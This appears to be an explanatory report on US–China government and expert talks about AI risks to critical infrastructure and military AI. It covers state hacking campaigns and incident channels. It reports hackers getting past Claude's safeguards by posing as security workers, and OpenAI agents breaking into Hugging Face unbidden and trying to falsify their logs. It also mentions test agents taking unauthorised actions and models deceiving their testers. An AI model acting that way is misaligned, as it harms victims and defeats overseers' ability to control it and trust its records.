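# US–China talks on AI in critical infrastructure and weapons, and the prospects for a lasting framework

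## What are the two governments trying to prevent?

Since 2023 the United States and China have held government talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), including AI-assisted attacks on power, water, health and communications systems, and the use of AI in war. Some of these talks take place at summits between the two presidents, and others in an official dialogue (scheduled talks between government delegations, which need not aim at an agreement). Scholars, former officials and companies from both countries also hold unofficial talks, where they can try out ideas that no government has endorsed.

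CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents, which they say Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two presidents also agreed in November to keep people involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

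Both governments describe their aims in general terms. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. China's foreign ministry said the dialogue was for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits. Most of the specific lists of dangers come from reporters and analysts. One list, by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, covers hacking of infrastructure, help for people who want to build bioweapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance.

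### The basic terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger lives or the economy, such as power grids, water, hospitals, finance and telecommunications. Power grids are the clearest example because so many other systems depend on them. When a regional grid fails, water pumps lose pressure, phone masts run down their batteries, and hospitals switch to generators with limited fuel.

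US and Chinese laws define critical infrastructure slightly differently. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines it by the consequences of a system failing or being destroyed. China's 2021 State Council regulations, which use the term "critical information infrastructure", count data leaks as well as damage and loss of function. If an intruder copied millions of patient records but left the hospital running normally, the incident would fit the Chinese definition more easily than the American one. Two governments that had promised to report "serious incidents" could disagree in good faith about whether this was one.

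Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, whether in weapons, military command or cyberattacks. For example, an intelligence service weaponizes AI if it has a model find a flaw in a water plant's control software and write code to exploit it. An accident is not weaponization, however much damage it does, because the harm is not deliberate.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. If a company asks an agent to test a website's security, it may probe the site, write and run its own code, read the results and pick its next move without a person approving each step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, were doing roughly this in what VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, calls a safety exercise.

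### Three kinds of danger

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that possible incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI. It helps to divide the deliberate attacks further by who carries them out, because a government can make promises on behalf of its own forces but not on behalf of a criminal gang.

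Deliberate use by a state is the hardest danger to prevent through talks, because the state planning the attack wants the harm to happen. Better information will not dissuade it. Mutual restraint might, if each side has some way to check on the other, or else strong defences and the threat of retaliation might. States also practise pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to an adversary's networks in peacetime so that they could disrupt them later. Bessent's remedy does not depend on China's agreement. He called the technological lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that, he said, are being used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

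The two governments' interests are much closer on criminals and terrorists. Neither gains when a terrorist uses a model to help develop a pathogen, or when a gang locks a hospital's records and demands a ransom. Each government can do most of the prevention at home, through tests of models before release, limits on who may use their most dangerous abilities, and ordinary police work. Talks can help a little, and Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release. But a detailed account of how to find a model's dangerous abilities is also useful to someone who wants to use them. Neither government can recall a model once its developer has put the files online for anyone to copy.

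In an accident, an AI system does something nobody ordered. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Between rivals, the victim could also mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. AFP quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

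Fast notice is the obvious remedy for that, but a government can only report what it knows, and the accident may begin inside a private company. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other, both would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

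All of these dangers can look the same to the victim for hours or days. Suppose a hospital in Guangzhou loses its records system, and the logs show traffic from a data centre in Virginia. The source could be the US military, a gang that rented the servers, or an AI agent that a start-up left running by mistake. Finding out who carried out a cyberattack and whether they intended it is called attribution. A phone call from Washington would help only so far, because an honest report of an accident would sound the same as a lie about an attack. To be believed, Washington would need to provide technical evidence that Chinese investigators could test, or have a record of earlier calls that turned out to be true.

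Some cases also belong to more than one kind. A military might send an AI agent into a foreign power grid only to gain access, and the agent might trip a breaker that nobody told it to touch. The blackout would be an accident, but the government responsible would have a strong reason to say nothing, because explaining it would mean admitting to a deliberate intrusion. This seems to be the most worrying situation an incident channel might have to handle, and the one least likely to lead to a prompt call.

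### Why infrastructure and weapons come up together

AI links critical infrastructure and weapons partly because attack and defence in cyberspace begin with the same skill. An AI model reads a program and finds a mistake that would let an outsider run commands. A defender uses that finding to repair the program, while an attacker uses it to write code that exploits the mistake. Both need the same search, so a government cannot ban the attacker's tool without also taking it from the people who protect the grid. The attacker then has the advantage of being able to act at once, while a water utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown before it can update its controllers.

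The other tie is physical, because armed forces send much of their traffic over commercial cables and satellites, draw electricity from the public grid, and move equipment through civilian ports and railways. A general who wants to slow an enemy's mobilisation therefore has reason to attack civilian systems, and a commander who sees the phone network fail around a naval base may reasonably suspect that a war has started. Sisson said that if an incident affected nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure, word of it should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

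The two governments have nonetheless discussed the subjects separately. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, described the AI dialogue in September as part of the trade consultations, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Defence officials held their own meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Separate talks let civilian officials compare safety tests without waiting for generals to agree on what is secret. But an incident that starts with a company's AI agent and ends in a military network would not fall fully within either group's remit.

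### What counts as an agreement

News reports use "agreed" for anything from a remark in a television interview to a ratified treaty. The table lists the forms of understanding from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What exists on paper | What it binds a government to |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readouts | Two summaries, one from each government, which the other has not signed | No legal duty; each government answers only for its own wording |
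| Joint statement | One text that both governments issue | A political promise in shared words |
| Memorandum of understanding | One signed text, often with procedures and points of contact | Usually a more detailed political promise; a legal duty only if the text shows that both sides intended one |
| Executive agreement | One signed text that a US president concludes without the Senate vote that a treaty requires | A duty under international law |
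| Treaty | One signed text that needs the consent of two thirds of the US senators present | The same duty under international law, with broader political backing at home |

A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting, containing what that government chooses to include. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that American and Chinese summit readouts can often seem to describe two separate meetings. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, for instance, the White House named rare earths, metals that much electronics depends on, as a supply-chain concern. China's main diplomatic readout did not name them, as CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* points out. But in September 2026 the two governments described the AI dialogue and the incident channel in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the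 Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI". Matching readouts are better evidence of a shared understanding than one readout alone, but they still give neither side a common text to hold the other to. Bessent's account of the November understanding on military AI is weaker evidence than either, because he gave it in a television interview.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a written agreement between states can be a treaty even if it is called a memorandum, provided that international law governs it. Lawyers therefore look at the wording, where "shall" usually signals a duty and "will" an intention. Even a modest memorandum can take a long time to negotiate. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Beijing disclosed that the two militaries were preparing one on accident prevention. They were still working on it in November, and progress had been slow amid differing views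 inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times, which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

The distinction between an executive agreement and a treaty comes from American constitutional law. For China, both are binding international agreements, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements under China's own procedure. Chan told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

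On this scale, a formal agreement is a single text signed by both governments, with the status of a memorandum or higher. A joint statement falls just short of that, as do the AI outcomes of September 2026 as the two governments announced them.

### What counts as lasting

A strong legal form does not guarantee that an agreement will last. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, an accord between the American and Chinese defence ministries on safety at sea, never went to the Senate and has survived several interruptions. Its working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026.

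Durability therefore needs a test of its own. A lasting framework is an arrangement with named offices, regular meetings and agreed procedures that keeps working through a crisis and a change of leaders. An outsider could check for it by these signs:

1. Each government has named an office that answers the channel, with technical staff who stay when the minister leaves.
2. Delegations meet on a regular schedule, whether or not the presidents are about to see each other.
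3. Both governments hold the same text on what counts as an incident and when they must report it.
4. Officials on both sides have gone on answering during a serious dispute over something else, such as Taiwan or chip exports.
5. The meetings have continued under a new American president, and eventually under a new Chinese leader.

The staffing and the text were both unsettled in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in comments to AFP who would staff each end. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

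So far, the talks have been timed around meetings between the two presidents. The September exchange came just before a summit, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, gave 27 November as the date of the next one, about a week after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They are due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Frequent summits give officials useful deadlines, but they make it hard to tell whether the talks would happen without them.

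Nobody can check in advance whether a framework would survive a crisis or a change of leader. The next American president takes office in January 2029. Triolo expects that an incident channel could stay useful when tensions are high, and that how long it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect the sensitive information they share through it.

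## What has already happened to infrastructure in both countries?

The United States and China each accuse the other of breaking into the networks behind essential services. The American accusations come with more published evidence, some of it from private companies and allied governments, while the Chinese ones rest mostly on statements by China's security agencies. The best-known cases on both sides began before AI agents could do much hacking, but they matter to the AI talks because they shape what each government would suspect if an AI system were found in its power grid.

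### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who, according to the US government, work for the Chinese state. Microsoft and US agencies first described the group publicly in May 2023. The fullest official account is a February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, wrote it with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency. The agencies confirmed that the group had broken into the office networks of several organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some of the victims were in Guam, a US territory with large military bases. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

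The agencies said the hackers study an organisation and its technical staff, get in through a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall, and steal an administrator's login. Once inside, they mostly use software already installed on the network, so that their activity looks like ordinary maintenance. After that they do very little except return occasionally for fresh passwords, which keeps their access working. In one case they probably did this three times in four years.

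That routine is the main evidence of the hackers' aims. A spy inside a company's network would normally copy files, and a water utility has few worth stealing. The three agencies therefore concluded with "high confidence" that the hackers were pre-positioning themselves to move later from the office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and switches. In one confirmed case they had already reached a control system and could have moved on to a second. A CISA statement, which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) also published, described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards preparing for disruption. CISA also quotes a 2024 US intelligence assessment that a strike would aim to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and hold up the deployment of American forces.

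This is still an inference about intent. The agencies have published no Chinese order or plan, and they have not accused Volt Typhoon of switching anything off. A government that intended to attack would want this kind of access, but so would one that only wanted to hold a threat in reserve.

Beijing denies that Volt Typhoon is a Chinese operation. In reports published in 2024, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called the story an American fabrication and blamed a ransomware gang. In April 2025, however, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the meeting, who said the remarks were indirect but the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. Beijing has not publicly confirmed this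 account. If the American interpretation is right, it supports the idea that China is holding the threat in reserve, because hidden access can deter the United States only if Washington knows about it.

Volt Typhoon kept operating despite publicity and a December 2023 FBI operation that disrupted a network of hijacked home and office routers it had used to hide where its traffic came from. In *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs, part of the US telecoms company Lumen, have traced a second network over three years, which they call Silent Train. Its operators pass their traffic through chains of hijacked devices that they take apart and replace every day. They can build a new chain in less than two minutes, according to remarks by the lead researcher, Michael Horka, in The Vanguard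 USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). To the victim, the traffic appears to come from a home router in the United States.

The size of the campaign is less clear. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. "Critical infrastructure" seems a loose description, since the hundreds of victims the lab notified include universities, IT firms and defence contractors as well as water, energy and transport organisations. According to The Vanguard USA, most of the targets had some connection with government or defence, and the group concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen thinks the hackers chose them so they could disrupt networks linked to the Indo-Pacific. The evidence on power companies is weaker, because DiMolfetta relies on unnamed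 sources for the claim that the group also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. Horka warned against treating the findings as a complete count.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a spying campaign against telephone and internet companies. The White House said in December 2024 that the hackers had got into nine American telecoms companies. The following August, agencies from 13 countries said in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) that the wider operation had run since at least 2021 and concentrated on backbone routers, the large machines that carry traffic between networks. The stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services work out whom their targets talk to and where they go. The FBI counted more than 80 affected countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking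 campaign has hit organizations*.

The allied agencies went further than usual on attribution by linking the activity to three named Chinese companies, which they said sell cyber services to the Ministry of State Security and to units of the People's Liberation Army. They said only that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. A congressional inquiry added a more circumstantial link in 2026. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that House investigators found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One firm's network appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. That does not prove that the firm helped the hackers, because carriers handle a great deal of traffic without knowing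 its purpose.

Governments tend to treat espionage as something they all do. When Fox News asked President Trump about Chinese hacking, he replied, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Preparing to cut off a city's water is more serious, and UN member states, including China and the United States, have endorsed a norm against damaging critical infrastructure in peacetime. In a telephone network, though, spying and preparing for sabotage are hard to tell apart from the intruder's access alone, because someone who controls a backbone router to copy traffic can usually stop the traffic too.

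### China's accusations against the NSA

China made its most detailed accusation on 19 October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which produces and broadcasts China's standard time. The ministry said the operation began in March 2022 with the theft of data from employees' phones, and that the intruders later used stolen logins to get into the centre's computers. It said they used 42 hacking tools against the centre's internal network between August 2023 and June 2024 and tried to reach a high-precision timing system.

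A timing centre is critical infrastructure because power companies use time stamps to compare readings from distant parts of a grid, mobile networks need synchronised clocks to hand calls from one mast to the next, and exchanges use the time to put trades in order. The ministry warned that an attack on the centre could disrupt communications, finance and power supply, but did not say that any of this had happened. The accusation is much like the American one about Volt Typhoon, because in both cases the victim government describes access and infers a plan for sabotage.

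In April 2025, police in the northern city of Harbin had put three people they called NSA agents on a wanted list over cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, which the city hosted that February. They also accused the NSA of attacking energy, transport, water and telecoms organisations in the surrounding province, Heilongjiang. The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the accusation about the timing centre.

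Outsiders can do little to test these claims. China's national computer emergency team published a technical report on the Xi'an case, but it is a state body, and no foreign company with its own data on the network has confirmed the findings. On Volt Typhoon, Microsoft and Lumen published data from their own networks, although both are American companies that work with the US government. This difference in evidence does not show that the NSA carries out fewer such operations than its Chinese counterparts. Chinese companies rarely publish accounts of break-ins, and documents leaked in 2013 by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described NSA operations against Chinese telecoms networks, including those of the equipment maker Huawei. Those documents are evidence of spying, whereas public evidence that the United States has pre-positioned itself in Chinese utilities is much weaker. A competent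 operation, however, would leave little such evidence.

### What AI adds

Holding access to hundreds of networks takes a lot of skilled labour. In the Volt Typhoon advisory, CISA and its partners described people typing commands by hand after long study of each victim. A shortage of such experts has limited large cyberattacks more than anything else so far, argues Sulmeyer (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, published by the research organisation RAND. Secrecy rules and the difficulty of predicting what an attack will do also limit attacks, he writes, but he expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

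Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave the first detailed account of such a saving in November 2025. It described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as legitimate security workers. KIRO 7's *Sci-fi meets espionage as cyber criminals use a popular AI platform* reports that they targeted roughly 30 technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets.

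That percentage measures the share of the work. People still decided whom to attack and when to move to the next stage, among other things, and those decisions mattered more than most of the rest. Anthropic also said that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, and that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. Outside security researchers complained that the company had published none of the technical traces they needed to check the story or look for the same hackers elsewhere. The estimate therefore rests on logs that only Anthropic has seen in full.

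More reports of this kind appeared in 2026. In July, an attacker with suspected links to China used AI agents against Taiwan's government systems, taking over 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel files, according to Il Foglio. Taipei confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not say who was responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* cites a Bloomberg report that state-sponsored Chinese hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The Taiwanese researchers behind the finding said these groups mostly used the Chinese model DeepSeek, which is cheap to run and less likely to refuse requests, though some had also used American models.

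On 4 December *The New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including networks that the CIA and FBI use. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusation and called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

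The published evidence in the Artex case is weaker than the headlines suggest. Gulf News notes that an FBI alert of 13 November described criminal use of Artex but did not connect it to the agency breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has seen a China-aligned group use the tool, but that does not show that the same group broke into the agencies. Artex is open source, so anyone can download it, and researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet by early November. Investigators have often identified hackers partly by their custom tools, but finding a free tool on a network is very weak evidence of who put it there if intelligence services and criminals all use it.

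Tests give a clearer measure of what AI models can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from gaining initial access to stealing protected data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring of 2026, and a later version of the model did so in 6 of 10. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so it shows what such a model could do to a poorly guarded network, like those of many small utilities.

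Attacking a power plant, however, requires knowledge that attacking an office network does not. Industrial controllers use specialised equipment and protocols, and an attacker who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the machinery they control. In the institute's separate seven-step simulation of an industrial control system, the best models available by February 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average. Mythos Preview is much stronger than those models, so the result does not show the limit of what later models can do. Volt Typhoon reaches control equipment through the office network, so a model that can take over an office network can already carry out a good part of that kind of attack.

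There are also signs that hackers are using AI to attack industrial equipment, though the suspects in the best-known cases are not Chinese. CISA warned on 19 August 2026 that hackers were using AI-generated code against components common in water, energy and chemical plants, according to the Center for AI Safety. A few days later, it emerged that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The same month, attackers hit more than 100 water facilities across the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that AI has changed which targets are worth attacking. A single small waterworks used to be hardly worth a skilled hacker's time, but an attacker who can automate most of the steps can attack hundreds at once.

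Some security specialists think the alarm has gone too far. Experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) said that familiar security controls and policy choices could largely contain the risks. The advisory on the telecoms campaign gives them some support. NSA and its partners found that the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, which suggests that prompt repairs would have stopped many of the break-ins. But the Carnegie Endowment noted in May that AI models are also finding unknown flaws, including some that experts had missed for decades. Those flaws are most dangerous to small utilities, which are slow to make repairs.

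### AI agents that nobody sent

In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company without being instructed to, unlike in the cases above, where somebody intended the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face the week before (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). About 700 agents took part and compromised some of the company's live systems. Australia later disclosed that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. China was neither attacker nor victim in either case, but Sherman points out that an openly available Chinese model helped with the defence of Hugging Face.

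Tests have produced smaller incidents of the same kind. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure does not measure how often commercial products fail, but it shows that such behaviour is not confined to one company's mistake. On 16 October three US agencies, including CISA and the NSA, published voluntary guidance that distinguishes these "control incidents" from attacks directed by an adversary.

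### How an accident could pass for an attack

The two categories are easier to separate on paper than during an emergency. Suppose an AI agent belonging to a Chinese software company escapes a test, enters the network of a power company in Hawaii, and causes a blackout. Nobody in the Chinese government ordered the intrusion or knows about it.

The power company's engineers find a Chinese intruder in the sort of place where US agencies have warned them to expect one. Volt Typhoon is the obvious explanation, so investigators will probably test it first. Stella Biderman, director of the AI research group EleutherAI, made a similar point about the Hugging Face case when she told *The Washington Post* that people would have called it cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* includes her remarks.

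Finding the real cause then takes days. The Hugging Face intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until 19 July, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*. Hugging Face had found the break-in by then but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI said so. This case was fairly easy because both companies were American and the one responsible came forward. Attackers work much faster. In some of the Artex cases the FBI described, they gained privileged access in less than three hours. A president could face demands for a response several days before anyone knew what had happened.

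Washington would presumably ask Beijing for an explanation, and Beijing would truthfully answer that it knew nothing about the blackout. Beijing gave a similar answer about Volt Typhoon, and American officials did not believe it. If the software company discovered its mistake a week later, Beijing would have to change its account, and the true explanation would look like something it had spent the week inventing.

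Beijing could hand over the company's logs, and American investigators could compare them with traces in the power company's network. A match would show which agent did the damage and how, but would not rule out that an official had asked for it. The logs might also be unreliable, since the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to falsify theirs. A complete set would reveal a good deal about what the model can do, so Beijing would have a reason to withhold some records even if it was innocent, and Washington would notice the gaps.

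Christopher LaRoche raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November 2026, but The Straits Times reports that he still called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" for incidents like the OpenAI hacks. The planned incident channel could take the form of a hotline, which would shorten the delay but not establish whether Beijing was telling the truth.

However, both governments have tolerated a great deal of hacking without using force. The United States responded to Volt Typhoon with public warnings, court orders and a police operation, and China responded to the alleged attack on its timing centre with a press statement. An intrusion that breaks nothing is unlikely to start a war, whoever is behind it. The danger is greater if an intrusion does physical damage when the two countries are already close to fighting, for example during a blockade of Taiwan.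 US intelligence agencies think China would be most likely to use the access it has spent years building at such a time, so American commanders would find it very hard to tell an accident from the attack they were expecting.

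## How were the first talks, in 2023 and 2024, set up, and what came of them?

Scholars and former officials from the United States and China began discussing AI and security four years before their governments did. The governments started in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised official talks, and their delegations met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Each side published a short readout of that meeting, and most other accounts are later recollections by Americans.

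### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

Diplomats call unofficial dialogues Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend. One of the best documented is between the Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It grew out of a session on AI at a Beijing conference in July 2019. Brookings scholars approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the two teams first met that October, according to CISS deputy director Xiao Qian in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said at the same event that he and his colleagues feared an arms race in which each country misread the other's plans. They limited the dialogue to two countries because they thought useful nuclear norms had begun between the superpowers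 and then spread.

The teams meet in third countries and had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* sets out several principles they had agreed on by April 2024. AI-enabled weapons should be used in line with the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and under appropriate human oversight. People, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. These principles did not bind either government.

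The group's main publication is a glossary. The participants found early on that they had no shared definitions of the terms they were arguing about, so each team wrote its own, and they began publishing the two lists in August 2024. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. China used a much narrower definition at the United Nations in 2018, under which a lethal autonomous weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. If both governments endorsed a ban on "autonomous weapons", it would cover many systems under the American definition and hardly any under the Chinese one.

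At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for discussing risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American experts defined "catastrophic risk" as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. No known attack on American or Chinese infrastructure comes close to that threshold, so a duty to report "catastrophic" incidents would not have covered any of them. The experts also defined an "out of control" military crisis, which includes cases where a government cannot tell whether the other side is escalating on purpose. A similar situation might arise if an AI accident were mistaken for an attack.

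R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who takes part in the dialogue and once worked in government, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can walk away from whatever the experts produce. He also said officials seldom have time to write 50-page studies themselves. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, admitted that some rounds seem to make no progress. Xiao thought the participants had come to trust one another, but that falling trust between the countries had held back work on confidence-building measures. These are modest steps, such as a notification or a hotline, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting forces.

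### Did the governments use any of it?

Colin Kahl, who led the American team, claimed in January 2025 that Biden and Xi had endorsed one of the group's principles in their November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with his claim, because the experts had reached the same position by April 2024. Kahl and Fu Ying could also have taken the idea to their governments, since he had been the Pentagon's policy chief until 2023 and she had been a senior diplomat.

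However, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) points out that the United States had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022. US officials therefore did not need the Brookings dialogue to learn this principle. The dialogue may have mattered more in Beijing, where the commitment was new, but neither government credited it when announcing the statement.

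There is less sign of influence on infrastructure. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl advised the two governments to discuss AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, dams, water plants and power grids. Neither government mentioned any of these in its account of the Geneva meeting a month later. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao called in May 2026 for a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The governments announced their incident channel four months later, but analysts were already discussing an AI hotline by June 2024, when China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called it "of questionable value" because earlier crisis lines between the two countries had worked badly.

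Institutions other than Brookings and Tsinghua also held talks. Camp and Bachman, of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024. In one of them, the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) assembled a team that included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, led the Americans. The two teams held their second meeting by video in August 2024, according to CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024). Only two of the eight dialogues concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models. Camp and Bachman complain that most had too few engineers and too many people from foreign policy and the military.

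### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together mainly scientists. They began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and are not strictly a US–China forum, although Americans and Chinese have been central to them. The organisers include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants signed a list of red lines. They said that no AI system should:

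- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

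The red line on cyberattacks is the most relevant to infrastructure, but it covers only attacks that an AI system carries out autonomously. A hacker who chooses the targets and has a model carry out most of the attack might not cross it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face probably crossed it, if the damage counts as serious.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and pointed to evidence that some models were already deceiving the people testing them.

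Governments and companies have taken up the general idea of limits, though not this list. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks, and named models that evade human oversight as one concern. The United States signed, but China, which attended, did not. At the same summit, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. Some American companies had published their own thresholds before the scientists met in Beijing, so it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed. The United States and China have not jointly adopted any of the five lines.

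### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, during a week of Asia-Pacific summit meetings. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety through government talks. Beijing said they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without limiting it to risk or safety. A complaint about computer chips would therefore fit the Chinese description of the talks but not the American one.

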